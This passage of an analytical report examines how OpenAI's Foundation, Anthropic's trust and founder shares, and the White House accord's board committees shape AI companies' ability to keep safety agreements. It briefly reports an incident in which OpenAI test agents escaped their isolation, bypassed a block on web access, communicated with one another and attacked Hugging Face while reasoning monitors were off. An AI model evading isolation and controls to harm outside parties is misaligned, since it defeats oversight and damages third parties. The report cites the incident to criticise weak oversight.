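The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint directors of the company, and it can also remove them. (The California agreement describes the power to appoint as "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove. Shareholders may therefore have some way to remove a director too, but they could not choose the replacement.)

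The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that contains the mission
- merge, or sell its main assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for an existing class
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

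This list does not include agreements with competitors. Unless the company's decision to join or leave a testing scheme counts as a safety matter, the Foundation cannot veto it and can only replace the directors who made it.

Because these powers come from the Class N shares, the Foundation keeps them however small its economic stake becomes. Later funding has probably reduced that stake from 26% in October 2025. Selling $30 billion of new shares at a $1.4 trillion valuation would reduce a 26% stake to about 25.4%, and OpenAI has raised much more than $30 billion. The stake would fall further if the shares OpenAI has proposed giving to the government came from the Foundation. Its dollar value has still risen. The Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's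 *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Even a 20% stake in a company worth $1.4 trillion would be worth $280 billion.

The Foundation may also give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a material cut in the rights of those shares.

### Safety without shareholders

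The most important condition is that on "safety and security issues", the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders or anything else. On all other matters, they have the usual duty to balance the mission with other interests. The new rule is narrower than the 2019 agreement, which put the mission ahead of profit on every matter, but it is stricter where it applies because directors can't consider profit at all.

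In the Hold or Skip game, if OpenAI's directors had to ignore profit, OpenAI would hold whatever the other players did, which would leave it in a weak bargaining position.

In practice, the rule leaves directors a lot of discretion. A director who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its competitors can argue that falling behind them would make the world less safe. Revenue pays for staying ahead, so directors can consider it again as a means to the mission. The agreements also don't define "safety and security issues". A shared test for dangerous capabilities surely falls under the rule, but a pact to slow down might not if directors regarded it mainly as a question of strategy.

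The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee helps enforce the rule. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. The committee oversees safety practices in how models are developed and deployed. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. A contract between the Foundation and the company must also give the committee what the California agreement calls an "effective approval right" over safety-related actions.

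This should make it easier for OpenAI to follow a common standard, since the committee could insist on one even if the company's managers disliked it. But the committee has no power over competitors, and no condition requires OpenAI to negotiate with them. The closest condition requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles, including those on sharing safety research and assisting a rival.

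Bonta's office can take disputes over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. Under ordinary PBC law, only large shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources to supervise companies like OpenAI. The agreement partly addresses this by letting California hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review major transactions. It also provides for regular meetings and a public report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission.

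### What changed when the cap went

The end of the cap changed who would pay for a costly safety standard. Suppose a standard reduces OpenAI's profits by $10 billion. Under the cap, the excess profits going to the nonprofit would have been unaffected if every investor was below the limit, and would have fallen by the full $10 billion if every investor was above it. With a 26% stake, the Foundation loses $2.6 billion in either case, and the other shareholders lose $7.4 billion.

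Investors therefore have more reason to resist safety costs if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is probably also when its models are most dangerous. The Foundation, which controls the board, has less to lose in that situation than the old nonprofit had, but more to lose if OpenAI is only moderately successful. A small complication is that, according to OpenAI, the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year.

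Lifting the profit cap probably made a costly common standard harder for OpenAI to accept, mainly through its effect on fundraising. Investors cannot order OpenAI's board to reject a standard, but they can decline to buy the next $30 billion of shares. Fortune (2025) reports that the October deal removed a restriction on raising capital that dated from the 2019 partnership with Microsoft. OpenAI wanted to be free to sell more shares to investors whose returns would be uncapped if the company succeeded.

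OpenAI's record doesn't show whether the profit cap made it more cooperative on safety. The cap was in place when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and intensified the AI race. It was still in place when OpenAI helped found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, but had been removed by the time the company signed the White House accord in 2026. Neither step required a sacrifice large enough to test the cap's effect.

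Some critics objected to how little the nonprofit received rather than to the deal itself. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. A stake that large would have made the nonprofit richer, but also roughly doubled its share of the cost of any slowdown.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI as a charity, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose to build a business. By then he owned a competitor, xAI, and in early 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI refused. The case went to trial in a federal court in California, and the verdict in May 2026 left OpenAI's structure unchanged. In September the Foundation still held its Class N shares, and the company had not amended its charter.

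Kolter testified at the trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's (2026) review of how OpenAI has kept its agreements accepts this as evidence that the committee uses its powers, though it is not publicly known which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

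The testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation does not need to do the research itself, but he did not mention that it needs to check the company's work.

### Part-time overseers

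When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who know the business well should be better-informed overseers. But they are also checking decisions they made as members of the company's board, and they may find it awkward to halt a product when they have just approved spending billions on it. The agreements require annual training on their duties to each board, which seems a modest remedy.

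In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both of its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain points out that both banks are prominent OpenAI customers.

The agreements also gave OpenAI one year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board. In September Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and he will be that second director if he stays off the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and he wants developers to work towards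 shared safety standards. An ordinary technology company would probably not give someone with these views a say over its releases.

The committee's members are all part-time, however, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. The Foundation could change this, because the California agreement requires the company to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

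Not For Private Gain's main example of weak oversight is a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during tests, and some 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and testing resumed three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors for the agents' reasoning on these tests. It is not publicly known whether anybody told the safety committee before the attack.

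Ordinary carelessness could explain this, so it doesn't prove that directors put profit first. But the committee's best-known power, over model releases, would have come too late, because the models did their damage during testing. Its broader authority over development might have been enough, but only if somebody had told the committee what was happening.

The attorneys general and OpenAI have a reasonable reply to these criticisms. Jennings defended the deal as one that requires "primacy for safety and security", and few other companies have overseers who can stop a release that management wants. OpenAI also paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticized the final deal as contrary to the charity's mission but called it a substantial improvement on the original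 plan.

### Waiting to sell shares

Altman has used the structure to explain why OpenAI is in no hurry to go public. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026), Ma reports that Altman thinks a listing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". Altman said OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. Basu reports that later that month Altman said a share offering would wait until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions".

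This argument is curious if the charter works as written, because directors barred from considering shareholders' profits on safety questions should be able to ignore public shareholders as easily as private ones. Altman seems to expect pressure that the charter doesn't remove, perhaps from a falling share price or from employees whose pay depends on it. He also had other reasons to wait. Ma notes that markets were unsettled and that SpaceX's shares had tumbled soon after their debut. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027.

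Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's approval rights would remain in force if the company goes public. The company cannot weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's written consent, but the people who would decide whether to give it are, with one or two exceptions, also directors of the company, which wants to list.

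## Anthropic's charter: a public-benefit corporation with a trust and founder control

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, which OpenAI has not yet done. Before the sale, Anthropic arranged its charter so that the new shareholders could not outvote its founders. It also kept an older safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of the board. Neither the founders nor the trustees have full control, so how reliably Anthropic would keep a safety agreement depends partly on which group would prevail if they disagreed.

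Outsiders had to guess at much of this until shortly before the sale. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, criticized Anthropic on 22 October for not disclosing the trust's rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the proposed charter along with its prospectus.

### Five classes of shares

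Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
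| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion. Together the seven own roughly 10% of the company, so their position is very close to that of the founder in the earlier example, who had 51% of the votes and 10% of the profits.

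The founders may soon have a much smaller share of the profits. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would cut their joint stake to about 2% without changing their Class F votes. A safety measure that took 1% off Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value would cost the founders about $1.5 billion today and about $300 million after the donations. They should therefore lose less money by being cautious, although a founder who cares about the charities receiving the shares will still mind the charities' losses. A founder who gives shares away may also keep the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

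### Electing a director

The trustees elect four of the board's seven directors, and ordinary shareholders don't vote on these seats. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the charter sets extra approval requirements for one of these seats. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

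Class A and Class F shareholders vote together on the remaining board seats. If every public shareholder wanted a director who promised faster releases and the founders wanted a safety researcher, the founders would win with 50.1% of the vote.

The founders need a majority among themselves to cast these votes, which means four of the seven, or two if only three remained. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back the safety researcher, three back the candidate who wants faster releases, and one abstains. If 70% of the Class A votes go to the candidate who wants faster releases, that candidate also gets 70% of the Class F votes and wins. Public shareholders therefore have real power only when the founders have no majority, which may well be when a safety decision is very expensive.

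The trust has also not always filled the four board seats that give it a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one was empty in early October. Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei's side would have won if the board had split along these lines over a release. The trustees could have prevented that by filling the seat.

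### Changing the charter

Under Delaware law, a company's directors must propose a change to its charter before shareholders can vote on it. If the change would harm the special rights of a class of shares, the holders of that class also vote on it separately.

To end Anthropic's status as a public-benefit corporation, the founders would first need a majority of the board. With all seven seats filled, at least one of the trust's directors would have to side with them. Shareholders would then have to approve the change, and the founders' 50.1% would supply the ordinary majority that Delaware requires, unless Anthropic's charter requires more.

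The founders could block an attempt by investors to abolish their special share, even if the entire board and every Class A holder supported it. They could reject the change in the general vote, and again as the only holders of Class F. The trustees have similar protection against a charter amendment that weakens Class T. Before the listing, loops found, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes.

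So as long as most of the founders agree, public shareholders can neither pass nor block an amendment. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to them that they generally cannot affect any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

### Removing the trust

The trust agreement has its own rules for amendment, separate from the charter, and critics have worried about them for years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by lawyers that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published in 2023, says that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust and its powers. Anthropic has confirmed that this would not need the trustees' consent. The lawyers called the power "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders if trustees misuse their position. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites the lawyers' statement about amendment and raises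 the concern that the trust may not restrain shareholders who can rewrite it.

How serious this is depends on how many shareholders have to agree. Earlier reports put the threshold at 85%. When the founders had only ordinary votes, most of the outside investors would have had to agree. If the same threshold applied today and counted the founders' special share, nobody could reach it without the founders, who would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, or 70% of all Class A votes.

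In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, the founders need help only from employees, not from outside investors. The two accounts probably describe different periods. Class E is new, carries no economic rights and exists only so that employees can vote on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Most likely, the trust's future is one of these issues, and employees now have the say that large investors used to have.

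If so, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used to bring back Altman in November 2023. They might use it to defend the trust against founders who had lost interest in safety, or to help remove trustees who were delaying a release on which the staff's wealth depended.

Removing the trust would also be a slow way to overturn a particular decision. If the trust's directors voted to hold back a model, the founders and employees could reverse that decision only by changing the trust's powers and then replacing its directors, under press scrutiny.

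The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three founders have been left in the Founder LLC for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. If the trust's share had gone as well, an investor who won every election would still need two annual meetings to take over a seven-member board. The charter's public-benefit provisions would bind the directors even if the trust's share passed to an owner who cared nothing for the mission. But those provisions are as loose as any other Delaware PBC's, so the slow elections might well be the better protection.

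### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and the trustees themselves elect new members, for terms of one year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees as of October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
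- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are independent of management while they serve, as Anthropic (2026) emphasized when it announced Bernanke's appointment. But Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go on to a senior job at the company, and a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

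None of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. The OpenAI Foundation's board, which includes Paul Christiano, now has more technical knowledge of AI's dangers than the trust does. Shah and Bernanke have useful experience making hard institutional decisions under pressure, but they would need other people to tell them when a test result was alarming.

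So it matters what the trustees are told, and when. The lawyers' 2023 article mentions a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. The pre-listing charter required notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the trust's directors could stop the transfer. An ordinary product launch may not count as a transfer, because customers use the model on servers that Anthropic or its partners control.

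Management makes day-to-day decisions on releases. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Sharma found one important exception. Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI poses the risk anyway and Anthropic's adds relatively little.

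There seems to be no public account of the trustees delaying or changing a release. They may have done so quietly, or management may have anticipated their objections. By contrast, Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay. The trustees can comment publicly in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from them. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, which is more than the law requires.

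### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Shareholders who bought after reading this warning will find it hard to claim in court that a delay took them by surprise.

Anthropic does not promise to put safety first. Its directors weigh profit alongside other considerations, even when deciding whether a model is safe to release, while OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore shareholders' profits on such questions. Anthropic decides on development and release case by case.

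Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also points to its core business plan, which is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Having told its shareholders so, it will have to explain to them any later agreement to slow down, even as part of an industry-wide pact.

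*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees' influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice.

### Protection from whom?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors ordinarily answer to shareholders through elections and legal duties, and that their companies often also pay them in shares. The trust changes who elects most of Anthropic's directors, and public-benefit corporation status loosens their legal duties to shareholders, but neither affects how Anthropic pays them.

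The argument for founder control depends more on the founders themselves. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They also owned little of the company by the standards of technology founders. Without extra votes, they would have had a limited voice after the company went public, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out. Rebelling shareholders could then have elected directors who saw safety testing only as lost sales.

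On this view, Anthropic can accept an expensive common standard that a company with scattered shareholders would refuse. This seems right, since no hedge fund can threaten to vote out Dario Amodei for delaying a model, but it is incomplete.

But the same votes protect him if he drops the standard. Popular AI objects that the structure puts authority over safety, access and acceptable uses in the hands of a small group for years. Founder control is not in itself a sign of caution, since Zuckerberg has it at Meta and Musk has it at SpaceX. If Anthropic behaves better than those companies, the reasons must be its founders' views and whatever the trust adds.

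The trust is meant to be a safeguard in case the founders change their minds, so it matters who can sue if Anthropic ignores it. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can. Other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the votes for a year and keep them until the case ends. Sharma notes that the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own don't count towards the total. On a rough estimate from the share counts in the filing, 10% is more than a billion Class A shares, worth over $90 billion at the offer price. Amazon and Google own more than that, but their shares have no votes. Shareholders need only $2 million of shares to sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing duty. If the trustees became too timid or too friendly with management, probably nobody outside the company could enforce the trust.

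Investors can also apply pressure without votes, which is another gap in the protection. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Delaying a release by some months could put that money at risk, regardless of who elected the board.

Sharma suggests that boards test themselves by working out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could probably afford one. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has $131 billion on hand. If a delay cost it a fifth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be about $3.4 billion, or less than 3% of that money. A long pause would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The charter would let the founders order such a pause, but the company would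 still have to meet those commitments.

### Who could sign an agreement, and who could leave it

Anthropic has reasons to want a common standard. Its *Public Benefit Report* judges the company's progress under five headings. One is that AI safety becomes "a universal practice backstopped by law", which Anthropic cannot achieve without its competitors.

Anthropic's managers would negotiate any agreement with those competitors, and the board would approve it if it was important, but the trustees would not have to sign. With all their seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and commit the company against the founders' wishes. This is hard to imagine, because Dario Amodei would have to carry out an agreement he had opposed, and the engineers who understood its details would all report to him. It is easier to imagine the founders proposing an agreement and the trust's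 directors going along with it because it fits the mission they were chosen to protect.

If Anthropic's board can join a voluntary scheme by majority vote, it can normally leave the same way. Public shareholders could not force it to leave, which should reassure competitors that worry about pressure from Anthropic's investors after a bad quarter, but is less reassuring to those that worry about the founders. Some of OpenAI's safety promises are in an agreement that California's attorney general can enforce in court. Anthropic was never a charity and has not had to make such an agreement.

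Anthropic could bind itself more tightly by writing a safety standard into its charter. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the founders could then pass it alone in an ordinary vote. Repealing it would take the same steps, so the trust's directors and the founders could each stop the other from abandoning the standard. A charter commitment would be far more believable than a press release, but it would be awkward to update as testing methods change every few months, because charters are not meant to be amended that often.

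For now, the closest thing to a lock on Anthropic's precautions is the rule that the trust must approve any risk report that relies on what other companies are doing. Anthropic would need to make that kind of argument if an agreement collapsed and it wanted to drop a precaution because its rivals had. In the Hold or Skip game, the trustees could veto Anthropic's decision to skip because its rival had skipped.

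A veto of this kind weakens Anthropic's bargaining position if competitors expect the trustees to refuse, because they will then treat Anthropic as an unconditional holder. If competitors expect the trustees to approve every time, Anthropic keeps its bargaining power but the veto protects nobody. The rule is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, not the charter, so Anthropic can change it without a shareholder vote.

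## The White House accord's board committee in companies controlled by founders

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own safeguards, but since September 2026 they have also had one in common with four companies that have no charity or trust over the board. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each signatory should have an independent committee of directors to oversee the safety of its AI. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.) The accord describes the same committee for every company, but how freely its members can object depends on who can remove them.

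### One page and four layers

President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text fills one page, and the signatures fill another. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

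1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop the model from hacking into systems or reaching them in ways its developer did not intend.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
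4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six AI companies had adopted several of these practices before they signed, though their controls don't always work. For example, the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

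The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, though competition law may complicate this. They accepted that the four layers might eventually become law, and committed to them regardless.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Basu reports, compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called it only "a start", as did Zuckerberg.

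At first the accord had no dates either. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
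| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it plans to introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The committee has the softest deadline, since a company only has to "aim" to hold the meeting. The dates also leave the committee little to review. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had a month at most by the time the committee meets, and the audit has no completion deadline. The minimum standards may come into force on the same day the committee meets to check whether the company is following them.

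The pledges remain voluntary, and the accord is described as "nonbinding" in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's leaders warned AI companies in October that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but no new laws or rules were discussed at its first official meeting on 15 October. That meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February, less than two weeks after the committees are supposed to meet, so a company that ignores the accord's dates may annoy the administration shortly before it makes that decision. This would probably worry SpaceX, which depends heavily on government contracts, more than it would worry Meta.

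None of the six seems to have named a new committee by early December. OpenAI already has a safety committee, but it belongs to the nonprofit's board, not the company's.

### What stock exchanges mean by "independent"

The accord does not seem to define "independent". Five of the six companies are listed or belong to a listed parent, so they will probably use the stock exchanges' definition.

Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange normally require a majority of a company's directors to be independent. They also require independent directors to set or recommend executives' pay and to choose or recommend board candidates. Controlled companies such as Meta may skip all of these requirements. The reasoning is that a majority owner can decide who sits on the board anyway, so an independent nominating committee would have little real power.

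Founders usually get their majority of votes through shares with unequal voting rights, which have become much more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have opposed the practice for years but keep buying the shares. These investments have done well in technology, where companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

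Controlled companies get no such exemption for the audit committee. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the rules made under it require an audit committee of independent directors at almost every listed company, controlled or not. A majority owner may be entitled to choose the managers, but everybody who trades the shares relies on the accounts, and the owner may have more reason than anyone to flatter them. (Newly listed companies get a year to fill the committee with independent members, so SpaceX has until June 2027 and Anthropic until November 2027.)

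By law, this committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, sets up a way for employees to complain in confidence, and can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense. The accord's committee receives reports and follows up on them, but the accord apparently doesn't say who chooses the safety auditor. If managers choose and pay the auditor, an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to go easy on them, and the committee may never hear about a problem.

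The exchanges' definition of independence is also narrow. A director fails Nasdaq's test if, for example, the company employed them within the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board service. Neither owning shares nor being elected by the largest shareholder disqualifies a director. The New York Stock Exchange states in its commentary that the concern is "independence from management". Audit committee members face a stricter test, which keeps a controlling owner off the committee, but the owner can still elect the directors who serve on it.

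A board committee is much better at stopping managers from cheating the owners than at restraining a controlling owner, and at Meta and SpaceX the controlling owner is also the chief executive.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge found that several directors who had negotiated Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla were not independent of him, although Tesla had classed them as independent under the exchange's rules. They had long business or personal ties to him, or owed much of their wealth to their Tesla board pay. The judge cancelled the package, but Delaware's supreme court restored it in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. Musk owned only about a fifth of Tesla when they negotiated it, and he has far more of the votes at SpaceX.

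### Who could remove a director who objects

If a committee member keeps warning that a new model is unsafe, the other directors can normally remove that person from the committee by majority vote. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally also remove the person from the board by majority vote without giving a reason, unless directors serve staggered terms.

The voting figures below are approximate. Those for Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia are from 2025, and the one for SpaceX dates from before its listing.

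| Company | Who has the votes | Who could vote an objector off the board |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 61% | Zuckerberg alone |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 79% | Musk alone |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% between them | Page and Brin together |
| Nvidia | Widely spread; Jensen Huang has under 4% | A majority of ordinary shareholders |
| Anthropic | The founders' share, 50.1% of general votes | The trust, for directors it elected; the founders, for the rest |
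| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, for directors | The Foundation's board |

Zuckerberg and Musk would rarely need to use these votes. Everyone on the board knows who has them, and the directors outside the committee could move a troublesome member to another committee before any shareholder had to act.

Before the listing, Musk held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and about 42% of its equity, so he is further from losing control than Zuckerberg is. The listing and the purchase of xAI will have changed both figures somewhat.

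At Alphabet, Page and Brin each have roughly a quarter of the votes. Nasdaq treats shareholders as a group only if they have publicly filed notice that they are acting together, so Alphabet isn't a controlled company just because its two founders tend to agree. If one of them wanted a director removed and the other didn't, the first would need about half of the remaining votes. A safety director at Alphabet therefore has some protection, though it is weak, as long as one of the founders is sympathetic. Safety directors at Meta and SpaceX have no similar protection.

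Nvidia is the exception. Huang co-founded the company and has run it for more than 30 years, but he has fewer votes than the largest fund managers, each of which has under 10%. He would have to persuade the board or many investors to remove a director who objected. But these investors own Nvidia because they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and they have no particular reason to defend a director who wants it to grow more slowly. Nvidia's committee may also have the least to do. The company trains its own models, but it makes most of its money by selling chips to other developers, and its directors have no authority over what those developers build.

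Under American securities law, if a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how it operates, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing, normally within four business days, and attach any letter the director wrote about it. A safety director at Meta could therefore do the company real damage by resigning in protest, whatever Zuckerberg's share of the votes. But the company generally doesn't have to make such a filing when a director loses a committee seat but stays on the board. The companies could easily close this gap by promising to announce any change in the committee's membership and the reason for it.

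### What happened to xAI's promises

Musk's xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024 without needing approval from anyone outside the company. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the Nevada records. The status had probably done little to constrain the company, since its loss went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

Later in May 2024, xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the finished framework in August.

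So xAI kept the promise late, and after the release that the framework should have governed. The sequence suggests that the legal form didn't matter much. xAI published no safety framework in its year as a benefit corporation, and it made its most specific safety promise just after that year ended. Musk could abandon the benefit corporation commitment and take on the safety promise because, in practice, he made both decisions.

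The company then changed owners twice but stayed under Musk's control. It merged with his social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. The safety framework was a company policy, not part of a charter, so SpaceX's managers can rewrite it without asking shareholders. The accord, though, seems to have carried over to SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks name xAI as the signatory in September, while the White House's December dates apply to SpaceX.

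The committee therefore has to come from SpaceX's board, whose members also oversee rockets and a satellite network. They may know a great deal about engineering safety, which could help, but they have to divide their attention between AI and these other businesses. The listing has also brought some outside discipline. As a private company, xAI did not need an audit committee and did not have to explain why a director resigned.

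### Quick to sign

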